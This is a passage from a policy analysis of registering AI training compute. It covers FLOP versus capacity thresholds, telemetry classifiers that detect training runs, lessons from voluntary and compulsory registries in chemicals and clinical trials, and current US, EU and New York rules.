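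Spending is easy to audit but is a poor measure of compute. At the €2 per chip-hour that the EngGPT2 developers assumed, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on H100s would cost about €140 million. If the price halved, a customer could use twice as much compute before reaching a fixed spending threshold. Discounts and cloud credits also distort spending figures, and a company that trains on its own chips may never receive a bill.

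The customer's purpose matters most to the government and is the hardest thing to establish. The export rule still makes one exception based on purpose, for data centres that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as an online shop's product suggestions, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale quotes a strict definition, under which the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work and must not generate new content. A provider that can't see its customer's code would have little way to confirm this, so a customer could escape registration by claiming that its project fits the definition. It would be safer to record the stated purpose in the register than to base exemptions on it.

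### The industry's request for 10²⁶

The draft rule of January 2024 did not specify a threshold, and cloud companies objected. BSA (2024), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, told the Commerce Department that "technical parameters of concern", a phrase in the draft's definition of a large model, was too vague to apply. It asked for a threshold based on compute, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's order. With that threshold, providers would have reported nothing about foreign customers below it.

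BSA admitted that its proposed threshold would catch some harmless customers, because providers lack the technical ability to tell what a large amount of compute is for. It also admitted that the threshold would miss powerful smaller models, but still thought it better than the draft's subjective tests. BSA had an interest in the outcome, since it was asking for a lighter duty on its own members.

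Heim and Egan (2023), researchers with no commercial stake in cloud computing, had already supported the same first threshold, 10²⁶, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* because it excluded every model then in existence but would cover the next generation. They wanted officials to revise the threshold as AI developed, and to collect figures every six months on how much compute providers were contracting to each region, including amounts below the threshold. A sudden rise in smaller rentals from one country could then prompt an inquiry.

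BSA also objected on legal grounds that would apply at any threshold. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, generally forbids providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. BSA read the act as requiring officials to get a subpoena for names and payment details, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The draft rule required providers to send much of this information routinely.

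The group proposed that foreign customers report their own compute to the US government and that the provider only check that they had done so. This is close to the receipt system that would keep sensitive answers away from a competing provider. But there would be no independent record unless the provider also filed the number of chips and the dates. If BSA is right about the statute, Congress might have to create an exception before a provider could file even those.

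### Telling training from inference

Providers may not know what a customer's model is for, but Heim and colleagues judged that they could probably recognise large-scale training.

Billing data gives a first indication of whether a customer is planning a large training run. Customers that order tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them are more likely than others to be doing so. Inference, which means running a finished model, usually involves many separate requests, so it depends less on all the chips working as one machine. But a company with a popular chatbot might place a similar order, so billing data mostly shows which training runs a customer could carry out.

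Coarse usage data can also help identify large training runs. Heim and colleagues expected these runs to use chips at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between chips and exchange little data with the internet. Six interviews with cloud companies, held between October 2023 and February 2024, suggested that providers often already collect such data to keep their services running well. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers build a classifier from labelled examples, ask large customers to declare what they are doing, check the declarations against the classifier's results and investigate doubtful cases.

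Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in related tasks, but researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. A few months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliably separating training, inference and other work as an open research question.

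The best evidence so far comes from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read nine standard measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, without looking at any code or data. Training affects these readings because the model processes each example and then calculates how to adjust its weights, and the second step takes about twice as much computation as the first.

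The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, recognising 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. On ordinary jobs of a kind it had not seen before, its accuracy was 97.6%, though it could drop much further when somebody disguised training in an unfamiliar way. The classifier also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, as long as that data covered a variety of others.

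No test used more than eight chips, and a classifier that works on eight may behave differently on 30,000. Large runs might well be easier to recognise, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data in regular patterns.

Two other projects tried to recognise training from its electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a whole building's power use. During training, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Their method found at least 96%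 of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

Neither result shows much about what a provider could do with its billing system. Gargiulo and Kulp needed special equipment on the chip's power supply, and Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data. The building-level method also responds to any other work with a similar rhythm. These techniques would be more useful to an inspector who didn't trust the provider's own figures.

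### What errors would do to a register

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers with large amounts of compute, 50 of whom are training models. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag 49 of those 50 and about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the flagged customers would not be training models. If the provider ran the same classifier on 100,000 customers of every size, still with 50 training models, it would correctly flag the same number but also wrongly flag about 3,060 others.

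The study's accuracy figures don't show this problem because training made up more than 60% of its runs. Training would probably be much rarer among a real cloud's customers. A provider should therefore first select customers by capacity, then use the classifier only on those customers.

Repeated measurement would also help, since a training run lasts for weeks and the classifier needs only seconds. The building-level method's false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window means nearly three false alarms a day at every site that is not training anything, so its results have to be combined. Averaging over many windows would remove the random errors, but it would not help with a customer whose legitimate work always looks like training, such as a laboratory running a physics simulation with the same rhythm.

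The harm done by wrongly flagging a customer depends on the response. A phone call is a nuisance, but suspending a hospital's service could do serious harm. Missing a customer who should be registered has no immediate consequence, and the authority has no reason to look for the missing entry.

Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to catch every run, while a provider would probably prefer to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Both could use the same classifier with different cut-offs. If registration depended on the classifier's result and the law let providers set the cut-off, they would have a commercial reason to choose one that led to fewer registrations.

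This is a strong argument for basing registration on capacity. A classifier error would then put the wrong description in a customer's entry, which somebody could later correct, but it would not keep the customer off the register.

### Why a fixed FLOP threshold ages

A fixed threshold can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, so a register meant to list only the leading developers starts to include others. Better training methods also let developers match an older model with less compute, so a register meant to list everyone who can build a model with a certain capability starts to miss some of them. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, about what the Portuguese company ordered.

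The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the problem hard to ignore when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It built R1 partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from how well its answers score. DeepSeek says that training the underlying model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips. At 40% utilisation that is around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the American threshold. The further training that produced R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 512 chips.

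DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It trained six small models on about 800,000 examples, most of which its large models had generated. Each took far less compute than training a large model. Regulators setting a FLOP threshold would have to decide whether the larger model's training counts towards the smaller one's total. A provider that sees only the smaller model's training couldn't apply a rule that counted both.

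Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. Much of the training time goes to producing answers, which is inference, and only some of it to adjusting the model's weights. A developer could leave this inference out of its compute total, and a classifier might mislabel it as serving users.

The total excludes compute used after training, although OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. A developer can get better answers from the same model by running it longer on each question.

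Training compute can still be useful as a trigger. The largest developers can use better methods too, and Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and the risks they bring, to appear first in models that use a great deal of compute. A high threshold may therefore identify the first company to build a dangerous model. It is much less likely to identify later companies, which can copy the methods, use better chips and perhaps train on the first model's output.

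### Revising the number or adding a second one

The simplest response is to update the threshold. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to do this, and Heim and Egan supported it, but BSA complained that providers could not plan around conditions that might change at any time. An annual revision announced some months ahead would address most of that complaint, especially if existing contracts kept the old threshold. Officials would raise the threshold to keep the list short but lower it to keep up with better methods, so they first need to decide what the register is for.

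The US government has already replaced one capacity figure with a lower one, though the two measure different things. An export rule of January 2025 made an exception for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in the rule that set the 12 million line, effective from 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The earlier figure measures the chips a buyer receives and the later one measures the remote access a data centre provides, but the change still suggests that a capacity number has no natural value either.

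Capacity triggers work the same way whether the customer is training, distilling, experimenting or serving users. They can also limit the size of the training runs that escape registration. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, so an authority can base the threshold on what a customer could train in that time. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in nine months, so a customer needs about 1,080 of them, or 17 million TPP, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority that wanted to know about every run of that size could require registration at that capacity. The existing threshold of 12 million TPP would cover any run above about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that a customer completed within nine months at one provider.

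A customer that rented only the 512 chips DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, which total about 8 million TPP, would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include that customer would also bring in many more with nothing remarkable to report.

A scheme with two triggers could set a low threshold without requiring a long form from every customer. The provider would file a short entry giving the customer's identity, number of chips and rental dates for anyone who rented more than a set capacity for longer than, say, a week. The provider would ask for fuller details only if the number of chips and the length of the contract made a run of 10²⁶ FLOP possible. Heim and colleagues also recommend tracking both the rate at which a customer can compute and the total computation, because a customer that trains one model in stages through different accounts may reach a rate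 high enough to draw attention in each account without reaching the threshold for total computation in any of them.

Under such a rule, the Portuguese company would appear in the register before its chips were switched on, but with only a short entry. At the same rate, it would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If it later asked for 33,000 chips instead, the provider would know from the order that the longer form was due.

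## Why voluntary registries undercount, and what compulsion changes

Under a voluntary register, the Portuguese company would appear only if its managers chose to list it. A listing might reassure customers or officials, but it could also reveal to competitors that the company was training a model, and there would be no penalty for staying off the register. When many companies stay off, the result is an undercount, the gap between what a registry lists and what meets its entry conditions.

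Voluntary registries miss some kinds of developer far more often than others, so they don't give officials the fair sample that random gaps would. The developers most likely to be missing include those a government would most want to know about.

### Who stays out

Chemical regulation offers better evidence on voluntary registries than AI does. In January 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to report the nanomaterials they made, imported, processed or used. Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, and regulators knew little about their risks. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes who responded in the first year and what they left out.

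Companies with secrets have a reason not to take part. EPA let participants mark information as confidential, and many did. Its list of participants omits the chemical names of all three materials that Dow reported. Other companies may have decided that even a confidential filing was too risky. An AI developer's sensitive information includes how many chips it uses and when, which a competitor could use to estimate the size of the next model and when it will be ready.

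A company may also gain nothing from being seen to take part. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, which all joined the EPA programme, have public reputations to protect. An AI developer that sells a chatbot to hospitals might also want to advertise its good behaviour, but a trading firm that trains a model for its own use has no one to advertise it to.

Some developers don't know that the registry exists or that it applies to them, but this probably explains less of the undercount than officials tend to hope. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and gave talks at over 30 meetings, yet only 29 companies and associations had reported anything by December 2008. Britain's environment department, Defra, had opened a similar scheme in September 2006. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that an advisory committee thought better guidance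 would increase participation. The scheme had nine submissions in October 2007 and still had nine in May 2008 (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

Companies that fear scrutiny have the strongest reason to stay out of a voluntary registry. EPA's programme helped it find several companies that should have filed legal notices about their carbon nanotubes or fullerenes, so any company in breach of the law had good reason not to take part. An AI developer that is a front for a sanctioned company, or that has let a thief copy its model weights, would have similar reasons to avoid a registry. Most companies that did volunteer told EPA what their materials were and how they used them, but very few sent toxicity studies, perhaps because they had none.

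### The developer's calculation

Let B be the benefit to a developer of appearing in the register, and C the cost, including paperwork, lost secrecy and any awkward questions that follow. The developer will register voluntarily if

B > C

If the law requires developers to register themselves, staying out becomes risky. With a chance p that the authority finds out and a penalty F, the expected penalty is pF. The developer registers if

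B + pF > C

If the provider has to file before it supplies the compute, the developer can no longer get the chips and say nothing. It would have to find a source that doesn't register its customers, at an extra cost M in higher prices, delay or slower hardware. It registers unless

M < C

This last condition leaves out B, which would make registration slightly more attractive.

Suppose, for illustration, that registering would cost the Portuguese company €2 million, mostly in lost secrecy, and earn it €500,000 in goodwill. It would not register voluntarily. If the law required it to register itself, with a €10 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be €1 million. Avoiding that fine and gaining the goodwill would be worth €1.5 million, still less than the €2 million cost, so the company would stay out. It would register only if the chance of detection exceeded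 15%.

If the provider must file, the same company has to compare the €2 million with the extra cost of buying from an unregistered source. On its €18 million order, a source that charged 20% more would cost an extra €3.6 million, so the company would accept registration. If the source charged only 5% more, the extra cost would be €900,000 and the company would switch.

A legislature can easily raise the fine, but the chance of detection depends on what evidence the authority has besides the developer's own reports. If that chance is 2%, the fine in this example would have to exceed €75 million to be a deterrent. A fine also has no effect on developers that have never heard of the law, but a provider that files for all its large customers will include them.

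Filing by the provider has a different weakness, because it works only while M stays high. That depends on how many providers the law covers, how well officials supervise resellers, and how easily a developer can train on its own chips without a provider.

### Counting runs and counting compute

Officials can measure an undercount in two ways. Count coverage is the share of eligible training runs that a registry lists. Compute coverage is the listed runs' share of the total compute used by all eligible runs. In the invented example below, 20 runs are eligible, five of them large and 15 smaller.

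| Size of run | Eligible runs | Registered runs | Compute of eligible runs | Compute of registered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 | 4 | 10 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 | 3 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 14.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.9 × 10²⁶ |

Seven of the 20 runs are on the register, so count coverage is 35%. The registry looks more complete when measured by compute coverage, which is about 61%, because those seven runs account for 8.9 of the 14.5 units of compute.

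If the missing large run were registered, compute coverage would rise to 75%, but count coverage would rise only to 40%. If five more small runs were registered instead, count coverage would rise to 60%, but compute coverage would reach only 72%. A few large members are therefore enough for a registry meant to show how much compute the leading developers are using, but not for one meant to find everyone capable of training a dangerous model, because such a developer may well be behind one of the 12 small runs still missing.

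Coverage also depends on the threshold. If the registry admitted only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would include four of the five eligible runs, and both measures would be 80%, even though no one new had registered. A claim that a registry is nearly complete means little without the entry conditions.

### Estimating what is missing

The example above gave the number of eligible runs. A real authority has to estimate it, and comparing two incomplete lists can help. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

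Suppose a voluntary registry lists 12 training runs and an independent database lists 15, with nine runs in both. The registry then includes nine of the database's 15 runs, or 60%. If it is equally good at catching all the other runs, its 12 entries are 60% of the total:

12 × 15 / 9 = 20

The two lists together contain 18 different runs, so the estimate adds two that are on neither. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 18 to about 23 through chance alone.

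The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a run more likely to be on the other. Secretive developers break that assumption. Suppose ten more runs belong to developers that neither register nor publish anything. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and the registry covers 40% of runs instead of 60%. The estimate is also too low if the database's compilers copy entries from the registry. If all 12 registered runs were in the database, the formula would give 15, and the database would appear to be complete.

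Missed matches cause the opposite error, an overestimate. A developer may file a model under one name and release it under another. If officials failed to match two of the nine shared runs, the formula would give about 26 runs.

Provider records would make a much better second list, because any customer that rents chips appears in them, whether or not it wants publicity. They would still omit runs on chips that the developer owns, so officials would have to estimate those separately.

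### What developers disclose about training compute

Anyone compiling an independent database of AI training runs has to start from the little that developers publish. Even Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is an estimate. Islam and Zaman found gaps in compute disclosure even among developers who had chosen to release their models openly, and companies that keep their models closed have more to hide.

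*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on what they disclosed about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index changed its criteria and added companies between the two editions, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive developers became. Still, the result does not support the idea that disclosure will improve if governments wait.

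These studies measure public disclosure. A voluntary registry could be more complete than the public record, because a developer might tell an authority in confidence what it would never publish. But an outside database built on public disclosures would tend to miss the same developers as the registry, which would make the two-list estimate too low.

### Nanomaterials in four countries

The nanomaterial schemes let us compare voluntary reporting with a legal duty in the same industry. Three governments asked companies to report, and France required them to.

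| Country | Arrangement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, from September 2006 | 11 submissions by December 2008 |
| United States | Voluntary, from January 2008 | 29 companies and trade associations by December 2008 |
| Australia | Voluntary, in 2006 and again in 2008 | 22 companies, then 7 |
| France | Compulsory, from January 2013 | More than 930 declarants by June 2013 |

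One enthusiastic participant can make a voluntary registry look much more complete than it is, as happened in the American scheme. When the first deadline passed in July 2008, 16 companies and trade associations had reported 91 materials, and by December the total had risen to 123. The chemical supplier Strem alone accounted for more than 50 of these.

EPA then compared its submissions with two outside lists, a check that few voluntary schemes attempt. One was a database of nanomaterials for sale, run by the company Nanowerk. The other was the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products whose makers claimed or implied that they contained nanomaterials. From all three sources, EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably producing commercially in nanoscale form. Companies had reported 28 of these to the programme, but had described only research, not commercial production,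 for 13 of the 28.

Coverage was therefore 31% of the chemicals, or 16% if we count only those that companies had reported as commercial. A single chemical can be sold in many sizes and shapes. Counting each of these as a separate material, EPA estimated that the submissions missed about 90% of those probably on the market. But they included 12 of the 14 materials that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had chosen for international safety testing. As with large and small training runs, the programme covered the most prominent cases much better than the total.

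Part of the gap may not be a real undercount. The outside lists included foreign suppliers and products that EPA's chemicals law did not cover, and nobody had verified the manufacturers' claims. But the lists were also incomplete. They contained 54 and 48 of the commercial chemicals, with only 15 in common by EPA's figures, so the two-list formula gives a total of about 173, nearly twice the 91 that EPA found. That total is probably too high, because a catalogue of raw materials and an inventory of consumer goods would not overlap much even if both were complete, but it still suggests that 91 was a low estimate.

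The Australian scheme also failed to track changes in the market. The regulator asked companies for information in 2006 and again in 2008 to find out how the types and volumes of nanomaterials were changing. Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010) reported that 22 companies described 21 types of material the first time, and seven companies described six the second time. Two-thirds of the industry is unlikely to have disappeared in two years, so the drop probably reflects companies' willingness to respond rather than a change in the market.

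France's law applies to anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that more than 930 declarants filed over 3,400 declarations in the first six months. The legal news service JD Supra reported 10,417 declarations in the second year. The Ministère de l’Écologie's report on the 2024 declarations gives 1,490 French declarants for the second year.

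This is a comparison between countries, so it can't show what would have happened if Britain had passed the French law. The French totals also include many companies that only distribute nanomaterials, and a substance can generate a new declaration each time it passes to another company, so it is fairer to compare declarants than declarations. Even if only a tenth of the French declarants resembled the companies Defra hoped to hear from, France still drew about eight times as many in six months as Britain did in more than two years. It is hard to think of a difference between the two chemical industries that would explain this.

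France's first year also shows that a law doesn't produce a complete list at once. The number of declarations tripled by the second year, although the industry can hardly have tripled. The reported quantity fell from about 500,000 tonnes to 397,000, though officials may have calculated the two figures differently. The largest producers may have complied straight away, with smaller companies filing thousands of minor declarations once they learned of the rule. A new AI register might likewise cover most of the compute well before it covered most of the customers.

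Registration should be easier for AI compute than for nanomaterials. Often only the chemical company itself knows what it makes, so even the French scheme is mostly self-registration. When a company rents thousands of chips, its provider has a record. There are also far fewer companies to register, and chips are easier to count than particles of uncertain size. The French case is good evidence that a legal duty brings in many more companies than an invitation does, but it provides little evidence about how well filing by providers would work.

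The French register's numbering system would be worth borrowing. Each declaration receives a number, which a supplier can pass to its customer, who quotes it instead of describing the substance again. *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), the report on the 2025 declarations, found that all but 8% of declarations used a supplier's number. A compute provider could likewise give resellers a number, so that the authority could trace a customer back to the chips without making the reseller reveal its supplier's commercial terms.

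### When medical journals required registration

Clinical trial registration is a closer parallel to requiring customers to file before they can get service. Researchers had long known that companies were more likely to publish trials with favourable results, and that a public list of trials made at the start would reveal the unpublished ones. A US law of 1997 required sponsors to register certain trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included several leading journals, announced that they would not publish a trial unless its investigators had registered it. Investigators had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and had until 13 September 2005 to register those already under way.

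*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of entries in the main American registry rose 73% in about five months, from 13,153 before that deadline to 22,714 after it. This comparison is cleaner than the one between France and Britain because it follows a single registry through a change in the rules.

Some of the increase came from older trials that investigators registered to meet the deadline. Publicity about drug companies hiding unfavourable results may also have contributed. The effect lasted, however. *Clinical Trial Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported that the registry had passed 40,000 trials by April 2007 and was gaining more than 200 a week.

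A registry's growth doesn't show how complete it is, because the total number of eligible trials is unknown. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) took 323 trials published in leading general and specialist journals and looked for their registry entries. Fewer than half, 147, had been registered before the trial ended and had clearly stated the main result they would measure. For 89 trials, or 28%, they found no registration. Not every journal in the sample belonged to the committee, but many of the editors who could have refused an unregistered trial evidently didn't check.

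The journals' rule resembles registration at intake because a third party withholds something the registrant wants. A compute provider has more leverage because it can stop a run from starting, while a journal can only refuse to publish a trial that has already happened. An AI developer also needs chips even if it keeps its model secret, whereas a drug company that never intended to publish a disappointing trial lost nothing by leaving it off the registry. Researchers could also try another journal if one turned them away.

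The medical case is less encouraging about enforcement. An editor who wants an exciting paper has a reason not to ask about the registration number, and a cloud provider that wants an €18 million contract has a similar reason not to check the form too closely. The law would have to make the provider's licence to trade depend on whether the record exists, or at least impose a substantial fine if it doesn't.

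### A compulsory register inside government

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a test of compulsion on the bodies that should be most willing to comply, the government's own departments. Public bodies fill in a template describing the algorithms they use in dealing with the public, and the government publishes the completed records. It published the first records in 2022, when participation was voluntary, and said in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments.

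*UK government failing to list use of AI on mandatory register* (The Guardian, 2024) reported in November that no Whitehall department had added a record since the announcement. The register then held nine records. A batch of new ones appeared in December, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2025), in *Use of AI in Government*, counted 33 in January 2025 and considered that too few.

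The National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023, and those that replied reported 74 AI systems in use (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2024). Not all of these would have fallen under the standard, which covers tools that affect decisions about the public or deal with people directly. But even if only half did, nine records would have covered about a quarter of those that did.

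Compulsion did have an effect, but only after newspapers and members of parliament had begun to ask questions. The number of records then nearly quadrupled within a few months. The duty was government policy, and departments that ignored it faced no fine, so F in the second inequality was close to zero until embarrassment acted as a penalty.

The case resembles compulsory self-registration by AI developers because each organisation writes its own entry and nobody else holds a matching record. It differs in almost every other respect, since departments don't compete with one another, can't move abroad, and answer to the same government that runs the register. If they took most of a year to respond to a requirement that carried no penalties, private companies are unlikely to do better.

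### Compulsory registers that nobody checks

A company can comply with a registration law and still give the authority little usable information. *Nanomaterials* (2020), by ANSES, the French agency that manages the national nanomaterial register, assessed 52,000 reports from the register's first five years. It found that 90% of the data on the materials' characteristics, such as particle size and surface area, were unusable, and that only 10% of the reports gave correct information about use. The government had been flexible about what companies had to supply, to help them get started. ANSES concluded that this flexibility was now badly damaging the register, and proposed ending the exemptions and creating a system to verify entries.

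In 2022, the online form stopped accepting "information unavailable" as an answer to certain questions for manufacturers and importers. That may improve the answers, though a company that doesn't know the particle size can still enter a wrong figure. The 2026 edition of the French report says judging the effect will take several years of data.

ANSES was concerned with poor entries and had no estimate of how many companies failed to file, and the annual figures don't settle the question. The number of French declarants fell from 1,490 in 2014 to 1,092 in 2025, while the quantity produced and imported fell from 397,000 tonnes to 340,000. Companies may have merged, given up nanomaterials or stopped reporting. The number of accounts on the website rose from 1,713 in 2014 to 3,574 in 2024, but the Ministère de l’Écologie thinks many of them are probably inactive. Without a second list to check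 against, nobody can tell whether an account holder who doesn't file has nothing to declare or is breaking the law.

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing, but many sponsors do not comply. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had posted 41% of them on time and 64% on time or late. The Food and Drug Administration could have fined offenders more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anybody. Reporting results comes later than registration and takes more work, so compliance with a short form at intake should be better. Still, the study shows that a large penalty achieves little when offenders are very unlikely to pay it.

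Banks were slow to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act until regulators enforced it. An AI registration authority could avoid the same delay by checking a random sample of large contracts against the register each year. If it checked 50 contracts and found five unregistered, it would estimate that about 10% of large contracts were missing from the register. The checks would also give providers a reason to register contracts they might otherwise leave out.

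Such an audit is practical if cloud providers file the registrations. The authority would need access to the contracts and billing records of a limited number of companies, and these already list the chips, dates and payments. If developers registered themselves, the authority would first have to guess which ones to visit.

### What voluntary schemes do well

The American nanomaterial programme failed as a census. EPA nevertheless called it a success in January 2009, saying that companies had provided a considerable amount of information that the agency "would not have otherwise obtained in less than a year". Defra (2009) similarly said that the British scheme was meant to build evidence so that officials and companies could have a better-informed debate about what controls would be appropriate. A government that doesn't yet know what to ask companies has good reason to start with a voluntary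 scheme.

A voluntary scheme is quicker to start because it needs no new law, but the difference can be smaller than expected. EPA held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and launched its voluntary programme two and a half years later. France opened its compulsory register in January 2013, also two and a half years after passing the law in July 2010, but that doesn't include the time needed to pass it. Governments could set up a voluntary AI register much faster than EPA did if they didn't try to perfect the form first.

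Volunteers may also be more candid about some things. Companies told EPA about materials they were still developing and the precautions they took in handling them, including details that a legal duty limited to commercial products might have missed. Developers might likewise be willing to describe unusual training methods to an official who couldn't punish them for it. This candour seems to have limits, since only four companies agreed to join the EPA programme's more demanding second stage, in which they would help produce new safety data.

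A government can learn from a voluntary scheme at little cost to itself. EPA discovered which questions companies could answer and how to tell one material from another, and it concluded from other countries' experience that such schemes need confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Defra learned that organisations were much more willing to comment on its proposed scheme than to report under it. It had sent the proposal to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies, over three times the number of submissions the scheme itself had attracted by the end of 2008.

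For AI compute, a voluntary trial with a few providers could settle practical questions before a legislature wrote the answers into law. Providers could compare their estimates of a run's size at intake with the customer's final figure to find out what utilisation the rule should assume. They could also see how long the form takes to complete. The participants would not need to be representative unless officials used the results to estimate how many large runs there are.

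A government may let a temporary voluntary scheme take the place of a decision on whether to compel reporting. EPA had estimated by January 2009 that it was missing about 90% of the materials, but it did not issue a compulsory rule until 12 January 2017, when it cited that estimate as a justification (EPA, 2017). The rule requires companies to report existing information once. A voluntary AI scheme would be safer with a fixed end date, a coverage target, and a government commitment to propose a law if coverage falls short.

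Voluntary registration will still have some value after a law takes effect, because a national government can't compel a foreign developer that has no business within its reach. France's nanomaterial register accepts voluntary filings from foreign suppliers, and the number of suppliers elsewhere in Europe that filed in their own name rose from 37 in 2014 to 86 in 2025. They have a commercial reason to file, since their French customers must file and need information that only the supplier has. An AI register could create the same incentive if domestic companies had to give a registration number for any large model they bought from abroad.

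The French experience also suggests that such filings will have gaps. Foreign suppliers don't have to complete the whole form, and the Ministère de l’Écologie found that their declarations were often incomplete. When a French importer quotes the supplier's number, the gaps pass into the importer's declaration and then into its customers' declarations.

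## Which laws require registration today, and from whom

If the Portuguese company completes its run and sells the model in Europe, it has to notify the European Commission. The run is too small for the register that New York State opened in November 2026. The US export rule from the same month doesn't require a licence as long as the company has no parent or customers in China or another restricted country. None of the three laws requires the cloud provider to report the order to an authority before switching on the chips.

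| | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | US export rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The developer | The developer | The chip supplier or data-centre operator |
| What triggers filing | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, by a company with revenue above $500 million | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Supplying more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies tied to restricted countries |
| What is checked | The developer's statement of who it is and who owns it | The developer's evidence about its model | The licence application, and the data centre's screening of its customers |
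| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day for failing to file; up to $3 million for some other breaches | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher; prison for wilful breaches |

### New York's register of developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original text would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the Act in December after lawmakers had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January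 2027.

The Act applies to foundation models, which are general enough to serve many purposes, and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A company that builds a reasoning model the way DeepSeek built R1 must therefore also count the operations used in the later reinforcement learning.

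Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training and intends to use that much compute, is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their headquarters can be anywhere, because the Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. It exempts some academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

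Revenue is an odd test for this kind of register. A start-up could spend €140 million of investors' money renting H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP run before it had sold anything. It would still have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it would not have to register. A small laboratory owned by a large bank would have to register after a run of the same size, because the bank's revenue counts.

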